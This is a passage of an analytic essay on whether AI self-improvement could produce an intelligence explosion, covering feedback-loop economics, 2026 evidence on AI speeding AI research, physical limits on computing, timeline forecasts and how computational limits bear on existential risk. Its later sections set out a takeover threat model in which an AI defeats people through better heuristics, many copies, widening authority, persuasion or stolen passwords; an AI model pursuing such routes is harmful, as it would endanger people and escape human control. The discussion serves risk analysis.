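Naam's other argument is about companies. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop has produced steady doublings but no takeoff, which shows that feedback alone doesn't cause an explosion. But Intel's engineers don't think faster when the chips improve. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who run on the chips they design and need two years of their own time to double the chips' speed. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series would finish within four years. That example assumes that the work is all thinking and never has to wait for a factory or an experiment.

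### The returns threshold

In economists' standard model of research, discoveries depend on people's effort and on how much they have already discovered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers.

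1. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that they need a third of the computing for the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this number at about 1.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms is the best measured of the three. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
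3. The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or computing. At exactly 1, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to just enough extra research to produce another doubling. With the first two numbers fixed, the product is 1 when each point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

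Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its AI made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points over that period, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, so each point was worth about 9%. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. Naam's k is one divided by this number, or about 1.8. If the company doubled its staff and computing, its algorithms would eventually be twice as good as otherwise, and the feedback would multiply that twofold gain by about 2.4 before it faded.

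Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-improvement doesn't yet sustain itself. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and they think the current figure is higher. The engineers' estimate, though, is very probably too high. The return to research is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But effort may well have grown faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

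A self-improvement loop that starts above the threshold may later fall below it. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient brings the total to just under 2, and further improvements to that step cannot raise it above 2. Better algorithms may also help only companies with enough computing power to use them. In that case, progress would stall if computing power stopped growing, however clever the AI researchers became.

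*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) states a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. This number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and gains multiply while it is above 1. In one example, the current research approach has a limit, and difficulty rises as 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to that limit. With a feedback strength of 6, the reproduction number starts at 3, falls to 1 two-thirds of the way to the limit, and is 0.6 at four-fifths. Self-amplifying progress would begin and then die out, though a new approach could move the limit and start it again.

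Burtsev adds two results. First, however much research a company does, its gains can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to build, gains grow by at most half every six months. Second, companies learn from one another, so two companies could together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains a further 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

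### Whether returns hold up over the long run

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in the 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't justified their assumptions about growth. Growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people. Thorstad doubts this because good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, computers face physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

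Thorstad criticizes Chalmers, among others. Chalmers's 2010 defense of an intelligence explosion uses a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. In Naam's terms, this means k is no greater than 1. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this to be generally true, and the table shows how much depends on it.

The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But transistor counts grew much faster than research effort. Over the same four decades, they doubled about 20 times while effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistor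 count. If chips did the research, so that effort grew in step with the number of transistors, the loop would have a strength of about 5 and progress would accelerate sharply.

That doesn't show that AI would follow the same path. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1 for AI algorithms, far lower than the figure for chips, and twice as many transistors don't produce twice as much useful research. But an intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas are getting harder to find, so a sceptic who relies on that argument has to say how much harder they are getting.

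Thorstad's point about modest gains in performance has a similar difficulty. Ratings of chess programs rise roughly in a straight line as their computing power grows exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same record looks like exponential improvement if we measure it in odds. We can't tell from either measure how good a chess program would be at designing its successor.

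Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues for sustained returns to better cognition, mainly on the evidence of human evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, yet our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Natural selection would not have kept favoring bigger brains if the benefits had been falling steeply. The step from an ape's mind to a human one also did not take exponentially more evolutionary effort than the steps before it. Yudkowsky infers that the returns did not shrink quickly, at least up to the human level.

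He also thinks human research is a poor guide to AI research. Adding scientists brings disappointing gains partly because people find it hard to combine their work, whereas an AI could become a larger or faster single mind. Most important, neither evolution nor science has ever fed its results back into the design of the brains that produced them, so records of past progress only show how progress goes without that feedback.

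This is a good reply to the claim that human intelligence is close to an upper limit, but it is weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human level. Evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for the ability to design minds, and the returns to the two may differ. Human brains have also stopped growing over the last hundred thousand years or so. Perhaps the difficulty of childbirth and the need for more food stopped them, and these wouldn't constrain a computer, but the benefit of further growth may also have shrunk.

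### Limits from data and hardware

Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a 2017 reply to Bostrom, argues that hardware and data limit how much an agent can gain by rewriting itself. Benthall models an intelligent agent as one that predicts its surroundings by Bayesian reasoning, in which it starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis and adjusts these beliefs as data come in. How well it predicts depends on its method, its hardware and its data. The agent can improve only the method by rewriting itself, and once the method is good, further gains depend on the hardware and data.

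For example, someone who has seen 100 tosses of a bent coin typically can't estimate its bias much more closely than to within about five percentage points. Halving the error takes 400 tosses. A cleverer statistician can't do better with the same 100 tosses, because they don't contain the information needed. Benthall concluded that fears of an AI improving itself into a superintelligence are misplaced, and that governments should pay attention to who can collect and store data.

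The argument is sound for an agent that stops learning from the world and only edits its own code. It doesn't show how far present methods are from the point where data run out, and there is reason to think the distance is large. Children learn to talk after hearing some tens of millions of words, while language models train on trillions. Part of the difference is that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task, but a designer could try to build in such preparation too. An AI connected to the world can also gather more data and rent more computers. Benthall's limits then determine how fast it improves, but need not stop it.

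*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, describes results that make these limits more precise. One, by Hector Zenil, is that models trained on their own output degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. A small example shows why. Suppose that 1% of a population has some trait, and a model learns about the population from a random sample of 100 people. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the sample has the trait. The model then never produces it, and neither does any later model that learns only from this one. Fresh data could bring it back.

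Chen and colleagues conclude that self-improvement loops do degrade when they receive no outside information, but that no practical system has to run without it. Researchers don't yet know how little outside information is enough. In one experiment, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new content fell by 55%, and the models ended up rewording what they had already written. After a single check in the third round, they produced new content again.

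The survey reports three other bounds.

- Chien-Ping Lu showed that no finite amount of internal revision lifts a system to a higher level in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems. That leaves a great deal of room, since all ordinary programs, good and bad, share the lowest level.
- Jafari and colleagues worked out conditions under which limits from physics and information theory rule out growth to infinity in a finite time. Nobody needs infinite intelligence for an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, so this excludes only the most extreme version.
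- Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied spending at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, to find out whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. In one version of their analysis it can, and an explosion driven by software alone is possible. In another, which takes account of the growing size of the largest training runs, computing is a bottleneck and the loop stalls.

Whitfill and Wu's result is the most directly relevant to the dispute, but it is inconclusive. Chen and colleagues themselves consider this question the empirical crux.

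They also point to research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. Self-improvement works best where a computer can check the result, as with proofs and programs, and worst where checking takes judgement. Twelve leading models asked to assess 1,099 research proposals were consistently too optimistic. However, an autonomous system improved a language model over several weeks without human intervention and came eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it detected that its own measure of progress had stopped tracking the external score and changed its search. But people had set its goal. Chen and colleagues note that none of the bounds limits what AI can do when people choose the direction, as they do at companies now.

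### Evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that number very uncertain.

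People still do most of the research, with AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The case for an acceleration depends on models the public can't use. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace.

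This is evidence against the strongest sceptical position, that AI can't noticeably speed up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about whether the speed-up will last, because a feedback loop that will soon fade can look the same at first as one that will soon accelerate.

The standard model shows why. Suppose that algorithms and research effort both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and that AI doubles the research effort once and then stops improving. In the simplest version of the model, where monthly progress is proportional to effort, the pace of improvement doubles immediately. But the easier ideas then run out sooner, so the pace is only 20% above the old one after a year and 6% after two. In a loop above the threshold, the pace would also double at first, but it would then keep rising.

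In METR's data, the faster pace held for about a year and AI's contribution grew over that time, so a single boost in October 2025 can't explain it. A series of boosts could, for instance if a company keeps devoting a larger share of its computers to AI assistants. That can't continue forever, since the share can't exceed 100%.

METR gave very little weight to informal polls of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. In these polls, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that would put the loop above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index than Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported an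 eightfold rise in the number of lines of code its engineers add to its software, but METR warned that it is hard to convert code into research productivity.

Other causes can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that the best scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering at roughly that time, and this new method seems to have caused the speed-up. A separate Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Progress may have accelerated on the first three because companies trained models for the skills they measure.

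METR also said the speed-up may be smaller than it appears, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In July, two of the economists who made the threshold estimate had written in a note for METR (2026) that an acceleration might fade out for many reasons, none backed by overwhelming evidence, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

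Under Burtsev's model, the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether gains multiply. A company with a reproduction number below 1 can still advance quickly through money and staff, and one with a number above 1 can advance slowly. To find out, an outsider would need to know how much each of several successive generations of AI models raised research productivity and how much harder the next improvement was to find. Anthropic has some of these data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The company therefore redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

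## Physical limits and estimates of how far off it is

Even if good ideas never ran out, a machine that keeps improving would eventually reach physical limits. But Yampolskiy, replying to Walsh, argued that these limits may be so far beyond anything we could build that we would never notice them. Physical limits would keep machines near the human level only if brains were already close to those limits.

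### The limits that physics sets

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (300 K) this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

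The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to the Santa Fe Institute. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased, 20 watts would be enough for about 7×10²¹ erasures a second.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, derived a much higher limit from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, then E = mc² is about 9×10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is about 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second.

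To compare these limits with the brain, we need to estimate how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on numbers with many digits). Carlsmith's preferred method starts from the roughly 10¹⁴ signals that cross the synapses between neurons each second. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOPs. After also allowing for uncertainty about the number of signals, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second plausible. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

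Counting a brain's parts can greatly overestimate its computing power. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick on the V100 graphics chip would similarly give 2×10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. A brain may also use many small events to carry out one useful step.

| Limit | Operations a second | Room above 10¹⁵ | Room above 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing bits with 20 watts | 7×10²¹ | 7 million times | 70,000 times |
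| Erasing bits with 100 megawatts, as a large data centre might use | 3.5×10²⁸ | 35 trillion times | 350 billion times |
| One kilogram of matter (Lloyd) | 5×10⁵⁰ | 5×10³⁵ times | 5×10³³ times |

The table overstates the practical room for improvement, because one FLOP involves many elementary operations. Engineers are also unlikely ever to aim for Lloyd's figure, because nearly all the energy in a real laptop is in the mass of its particles, and the machine uses billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd notes that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach such limits. Landauer's limit covers only erasure. Operations that can be undone, such as switching a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0, need not release any heat in principle. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be built from such operations, though nobody makes practical computers that way.

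Physical limits rule out some computations. Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, which is too few to try every setting of 400 on-off switches. But a good method may not need to try them all, as satisfiability solvers show.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

The largest public argument about how much room remains began in 2021, when Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, who works on graphics processors and neural networks, thinks the factor is about ten. His *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the table's first row compares the wrong things, because a synapse does much more than erase a bit.

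1. A signal through a synapse amounts to multiplying two numbers, with a precision of up to about 8 bits.
2. The synapse does this with a crowd of charged particles, whose numbers fluctuate at random. To get 8 bits of precision despite the noise, it needs about 100,000 of them.
3. Each particle needs about 0.1 electronvolts, roughly six times Landauer's minimum. One multiplication therefore costs at least 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules.
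4. At 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that is 1.6 watts. A 20-watt brain is then only about 12 times above the minimum.

The estimate of the minimum energy the brain needs depends heavily on the assumed precision of its synapses. The number of particles required rises about fourfold with each extra bit, and Cannell cites measurements that put one group of synapses at around 5 bits. At 5 bits the minimum would be 64 times lower than at 8 bits, and the brain would have about 800 times the energy it needs. Cannell replies that precision varies between synapses and that the most precise ones account for most of the total.

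Cannell also argued that sending a bit along a wire takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, so this would leave little room for improvement in either. Critics focused on this claim. One of them calculated the energy used by a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

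In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explains why chips nevertheless lose about as much energy as Cannell's formula predicts. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, but engineers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the loss is about 500,000 times greater than it has to be. Byrnes describes several kinds of switch that might work at low voltage, some of which have been demonstrated in laboratories, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

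Specialists interviewed in 2020 by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. The physicist Jess Riedel thought this very unlikely (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*). David Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along its length (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*).

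Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ran a small prize contest to test them. All four winners were critics, including Byrnes and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, who had written *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel reported becoming "much more skeptical" and called the model of wires "likely invalid", but still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible. His verdict is weak evidence because he describes himself as a layman, but the cable is strong evidence because anyone can check the arithmetic. Cannell's claim about a fundamental limit on wires looks wrong, but the claim that ordinary chips are within a factor of 10 to 100 of what engineers can practically achieve could still be right.

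### What an efficient brain would imply

If Cannell is right that the brain is near the practical limit of efficiency, builders will have used up most of the possible hardware progress just to match it. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, a machine that matched it would have perhaps two decades of hardware progress still ahead, which an intelligence explosion might compress into a much shorter time. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues against the claim that a machine could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

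This is an argument for a slower takeoff, but if anything it brings the expected date of human-level AI closer. If the brain is efficient, it can't be doing vastly more computing on 20 watts than a graphics chip does on 300. Cannell thinks a single chip from 2021 could already do a brain's arithmetic but lacked the memory to hold a brain-sized network. About 1,000 such chips together could hold one, and they could then run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed on roughly a megawatt. On this view, the missing piece was the knowledge of how to train the network.

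Even if a computer is no more energy-efficient than a brain, it can use more power, whereas a brain is limited to the energy its owner gets from food. Cannell calculates that a computer with a brain's design and efficiency would need about 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times faster than a brain, and would produce about as much heat per square centimetre as an existing graphics chip. A company could easily supply that much power. However, nobody has built such a computer, and adding ordinary graphics chips mainly makes it possible to run more copies of an AI, not faster ones.

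Commenters on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) made the same point. One wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled an exchange about birds, which may use less energy per mile than a jet but can't match its speed or carry as many passengers. According to the same commenter, Cannell accepted that energy wouldn't be a tight constraint on the first human-level machines, though energy would become a larger share of the cost.

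Part of Cannell's argument still holds. If better chips aren't available, getting more computing power requires more factories and power stations, which take years to build. Better algorithms would avoid that delay because they need no new hardware. Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms are close to optimal too, partly because people can recognise what they see in about a tenth of a second, which allows only a dozen or so steps between groups of neurons. That is evidence about vision, and it falls far short of showing that nothing could reason much better than people do on the same hardware.

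### Forecasts from hardware

A claim that superintelligence is far off depends on a rate of progress, which physics doesn't determine. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". In 2000 he calculated that two more decades of progress at that pace would produce computers that store and process information on individual atoms. The pace didn't hold, and Cannell estimates that chips made in 2021 still used a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched.

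Early forecasts of human-level AI estimated when a computer would match the brain's processing power. According to Dettmers (2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that this would happen in 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by 2030. The hardware forecast was reasonable. Carlsmith notes that the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4×10¹⁷ FLOPs a second in 2020, above the plausible range for the brain.

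Estimates based on other measures differ somewhat. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared how quickly brains and computers move information, rather than how quickly they calculate. It estimated that the brain moves information one to thirty times as fast as the best supercomputer of the time, and that a machine matching the brain on this measure would cost $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years.

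Hardware that matches the brain still needs a program to run, and in machine learning that program comes from training, which takes much more computation than running the program. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A useful forecast therefore has to estimate how much computation training will take.

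### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her method has three steps.

1. Estimate how many FLOPs it would take to train a human-level system, using biology as a guide. For example, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Another anchor counts the computing in the brains of all animals since neurons first evolved. Others start from the size of the brain and ask how much training a network of that size would need, depending on whether it must learn tasks that last seconds or years. Cotra took a weighted average of the results.
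2. Estimate how quickly effective computing grows. This combines spending on AI, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress.
3. Work out when the largest affordable training run reaches the requirement.

Cotra's calculation put the median date in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) examines why the original date now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra had expected effective computing to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but data from Epoch AI put the factor at 10.7.

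GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, and the requirement was roughly 10¹² times higher. Closing that gap takes 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and 12 years if it is 10.7 times a year. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. People who ridiculed the anchors were therefore mostly attacking the requirement, which affects the date less than the growth rate does.

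Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Cotra relied on a study that found the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a human-level system, about 30% a year. But researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that old task. At the frontier, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had written that this was the least-researched part of the model, and the critic nostalgebraist pointed out the weakness at the time. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, the resulting estimate was 2030.

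Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to find a new approach that wouldn't fit a smooth trend of algorithmic progress, much as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for something better and probably find it sooner. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and that smooth trends had predicted progress well. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but the reason was that existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

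Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the forecast but still defended it. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that its purpose is to set limits on the plausible dates. Even this modest use assumes that methods something like today's would work given enough computing.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

If growth has continued at the rate Epoch measured, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 2×10²⁶ FLOPs, some 2,000 times as many as GPT-3. Better algorithms also make each FLOP about 700 times as effective. Together, these gains would mean effective computing has risen by about six of the twelve powers of ten in six years, compared with a little over three at Cotra's rate.

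AI capabilities have also advanced. In February, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI systems were about to manage tasks that take a person a day. By December, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that systems would need to handle tasks lasting from a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development.

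In February, published forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the people who gave later dates mostly expected present methods to fail. Since then, AI systems have settled dozens of well-known mathematical problems, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at twice their earlier pace. Both are reasons to favour the earlier part of the range, though they are weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to test. A forecast for superintelligence must also include the time needed to get from human level to superintelligence, which depends on how much progress further research yields.

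A sceptic's strongest argument for a later date is that growth in computing will stop. Spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely, because the world economy is finite. Suppose effective computing grows 10.7 times a year until 2030, and then only algorithms improve. In 2030 it would still be just under two powers of ten short of Cotra's average requirement. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the gap would close in about 2034. If they improved by only 30% a year, perhaps because researchers no longer had more computers for experiments, it would close in about 2045. With that slower progress and a requirement 1,000 times higher than Cotra's average, it would close in about 2071.

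On these numbers, a date several decades away could be right, but only if growth in computing halts, algorithmic progress slows sharply and the requirement turns out to be much higher, all at once. One could instead argue that no amount of training with present methods would be enough. In that case the anchors can't be used to estimate a date, and the wait would depend on how soon somebody finds a better method.

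## From a limit on intelligence to a conclusion about risk

A computational limit bears on existential risk only if it stops a machine from doing something that a catastrophe requires. Sceptics often leave out this link between the limit and the risk, but Gwern's reconstruction of their argument includes it in steps 4 to 8. According to these steps, an AI that can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals earns only slightly greater rewards (4), which make little difference in the long run (5), so the consequences of one AI (6) and of all AIs together (7 and 8) are small.

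### What a small advantage is worth

Step 4 often fails when agents compete, because the reward then depends on who is better and hardly at all on the size of the lead. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second still takes first prize. Gwern's commercial example is shipping, where profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a firm with revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million cuts its costs by 1.5% through better planning, it saves about £1.5 million and its profit rises by nearly half.

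The sceptic is right about some tasks, though. If the firm's routes were already within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, like the 2007 tour of the world map, perfect planning would save it at most £46,000 and raise its profit by at most 1.5%. The reward depends on how far current practice falls short of the best possible and on how narrow the gap is between winning and losing, and we can't learn either of these from a problem's complexity class.

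Step 5 doesn't account for how advantages accumulate. Gwern illustrates this with chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2,882, and Komodo, probably the best chess program of 2016, was rated about 3,358.

1. The gap is 476 points. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 1/1.065, or about 0.94 points a game.
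2. If we ignore draws, Komodo wins 94% of games and Carlsen wins 6%.
3. To win a five-game match, Carlsen must win at least three games. The chance of this is 10 × 0.061³ × 0.939² for exactly three wins, plus much smaller terms for four and five, or about 0.002 in total.
4. Komodo therefore wins about 99.8% of matches and loses about one in 500.

Ratings count a draw as half a point, so Komodo could get the same score by winning 88% of games and drawing the rest. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if it drew every game, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

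A gap of 476 points is large, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller gaps. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

In chess, unlike in a real conflict, both sides start with equal armies. A program that began every game without its queen and rooks would lose to many ordinary players. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that superhuman thinking alone is not enough to show that an AI system is dangerous, because what it can do also depends on its resources, the authority people give it, and how well it works with other systems and people. They add that operators may expand a system's role over time, so the initial limits on its access are only partial evidence of what the limits will be later.

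Compounding also depends on how long each round takes. If two investment funds start equal and one grows 1% more than the other each year, it takes about 70 years to become twice as large as the other. With a 1% advantage every day, it would be about 38 times as large after one year. So a sceptic who can show that an AI's advantages would accumulate in slow rounds has a much better argument than one who shows only that they are small.

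### Copies of a mind

Steps 6 and 7 extend a claim about one AI to all AIs, but many small effects can add up to a large one. Gwern points out that a world-class human Go player takes at least 15 years to train, after selection from millions of children, while anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, to another computer. Gwern also considers whole-brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a particular person's brain. Such a mind would solve no harder problems than the person did, but if millions or billions of them could run on cheap hardware, they would transform the economy.

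A million copies of one good engineer, working around the clock, would work as many hours as 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks. At ten times human speed, they would match 42 million. No copy needs to be better than the original at anything, so a proof that machines can never exceed human ability wouldn't establish a limit on what the copies could do together.

Copies need chips and electricity, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share a model or data can produce correlated errors. Such errors make a population of copies less creative than the same number of different people. They may not make the copies safer, though, because if one copy has a dangerous flaw, the others probably have it too.

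### Better heuristics than ours

Most people on both sides accept that P≠NP and that no machine is omnipotent. In a survey of the P versus NP problem in Nash and Rassias's *Open Problems in Mathematics* (2016), Scott Aaronson explained why this doesn't settle the question of risk. To defeat humanity, he wrote, robots presumably wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. They would only have to be smarter than us, with imperfect rules of thumb that are better than those evolution gave us. He added that a proof that P = NP might bring a robot uprising closer but wouldn't make it certain.

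In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, a blog post, Aaronson adds that people with a hard problem often need only a better solution than their competitors', not the best one. He also calls it a common misunderstanding that P≠NP would prevent computers from replacing mathematicians. He says P≠NP suggests only that machines, once they overtake us, will have no more of a general method for mathematical discovery than we have.

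The remark describes what would be enough to defeat humanity, and is not evidence that machines will ever have the better heuristics. Aaronson also warned in the survey against assuming that good heuristics always exist. Cryptographers rely on problems for which nobody has good heuristics, and experience makes hard problems look rarer than they are, because people don't attempt searches they know are hopeless. A sceptic can therefore point to particular barriers that a cleverer machine couldn't get past, such as a well-made cipher. But computational hardness would protect people only if every route to a catastrophe had to pass through such a barrier, and persuading someone, stealing a password or outbidding a rival doesn't seem to require getting past one.

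### Waiting for experiments

The sceptic's best reply is that thinking is only part of the work of developing new drugs, materials and machines. These also need tests, and a more intelligent researcher has to wait just as long for cells in a dish to grow.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast.

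They argue, however, that thinking can replace some of the waiting. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, use a simulation, find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whichever theory is true.

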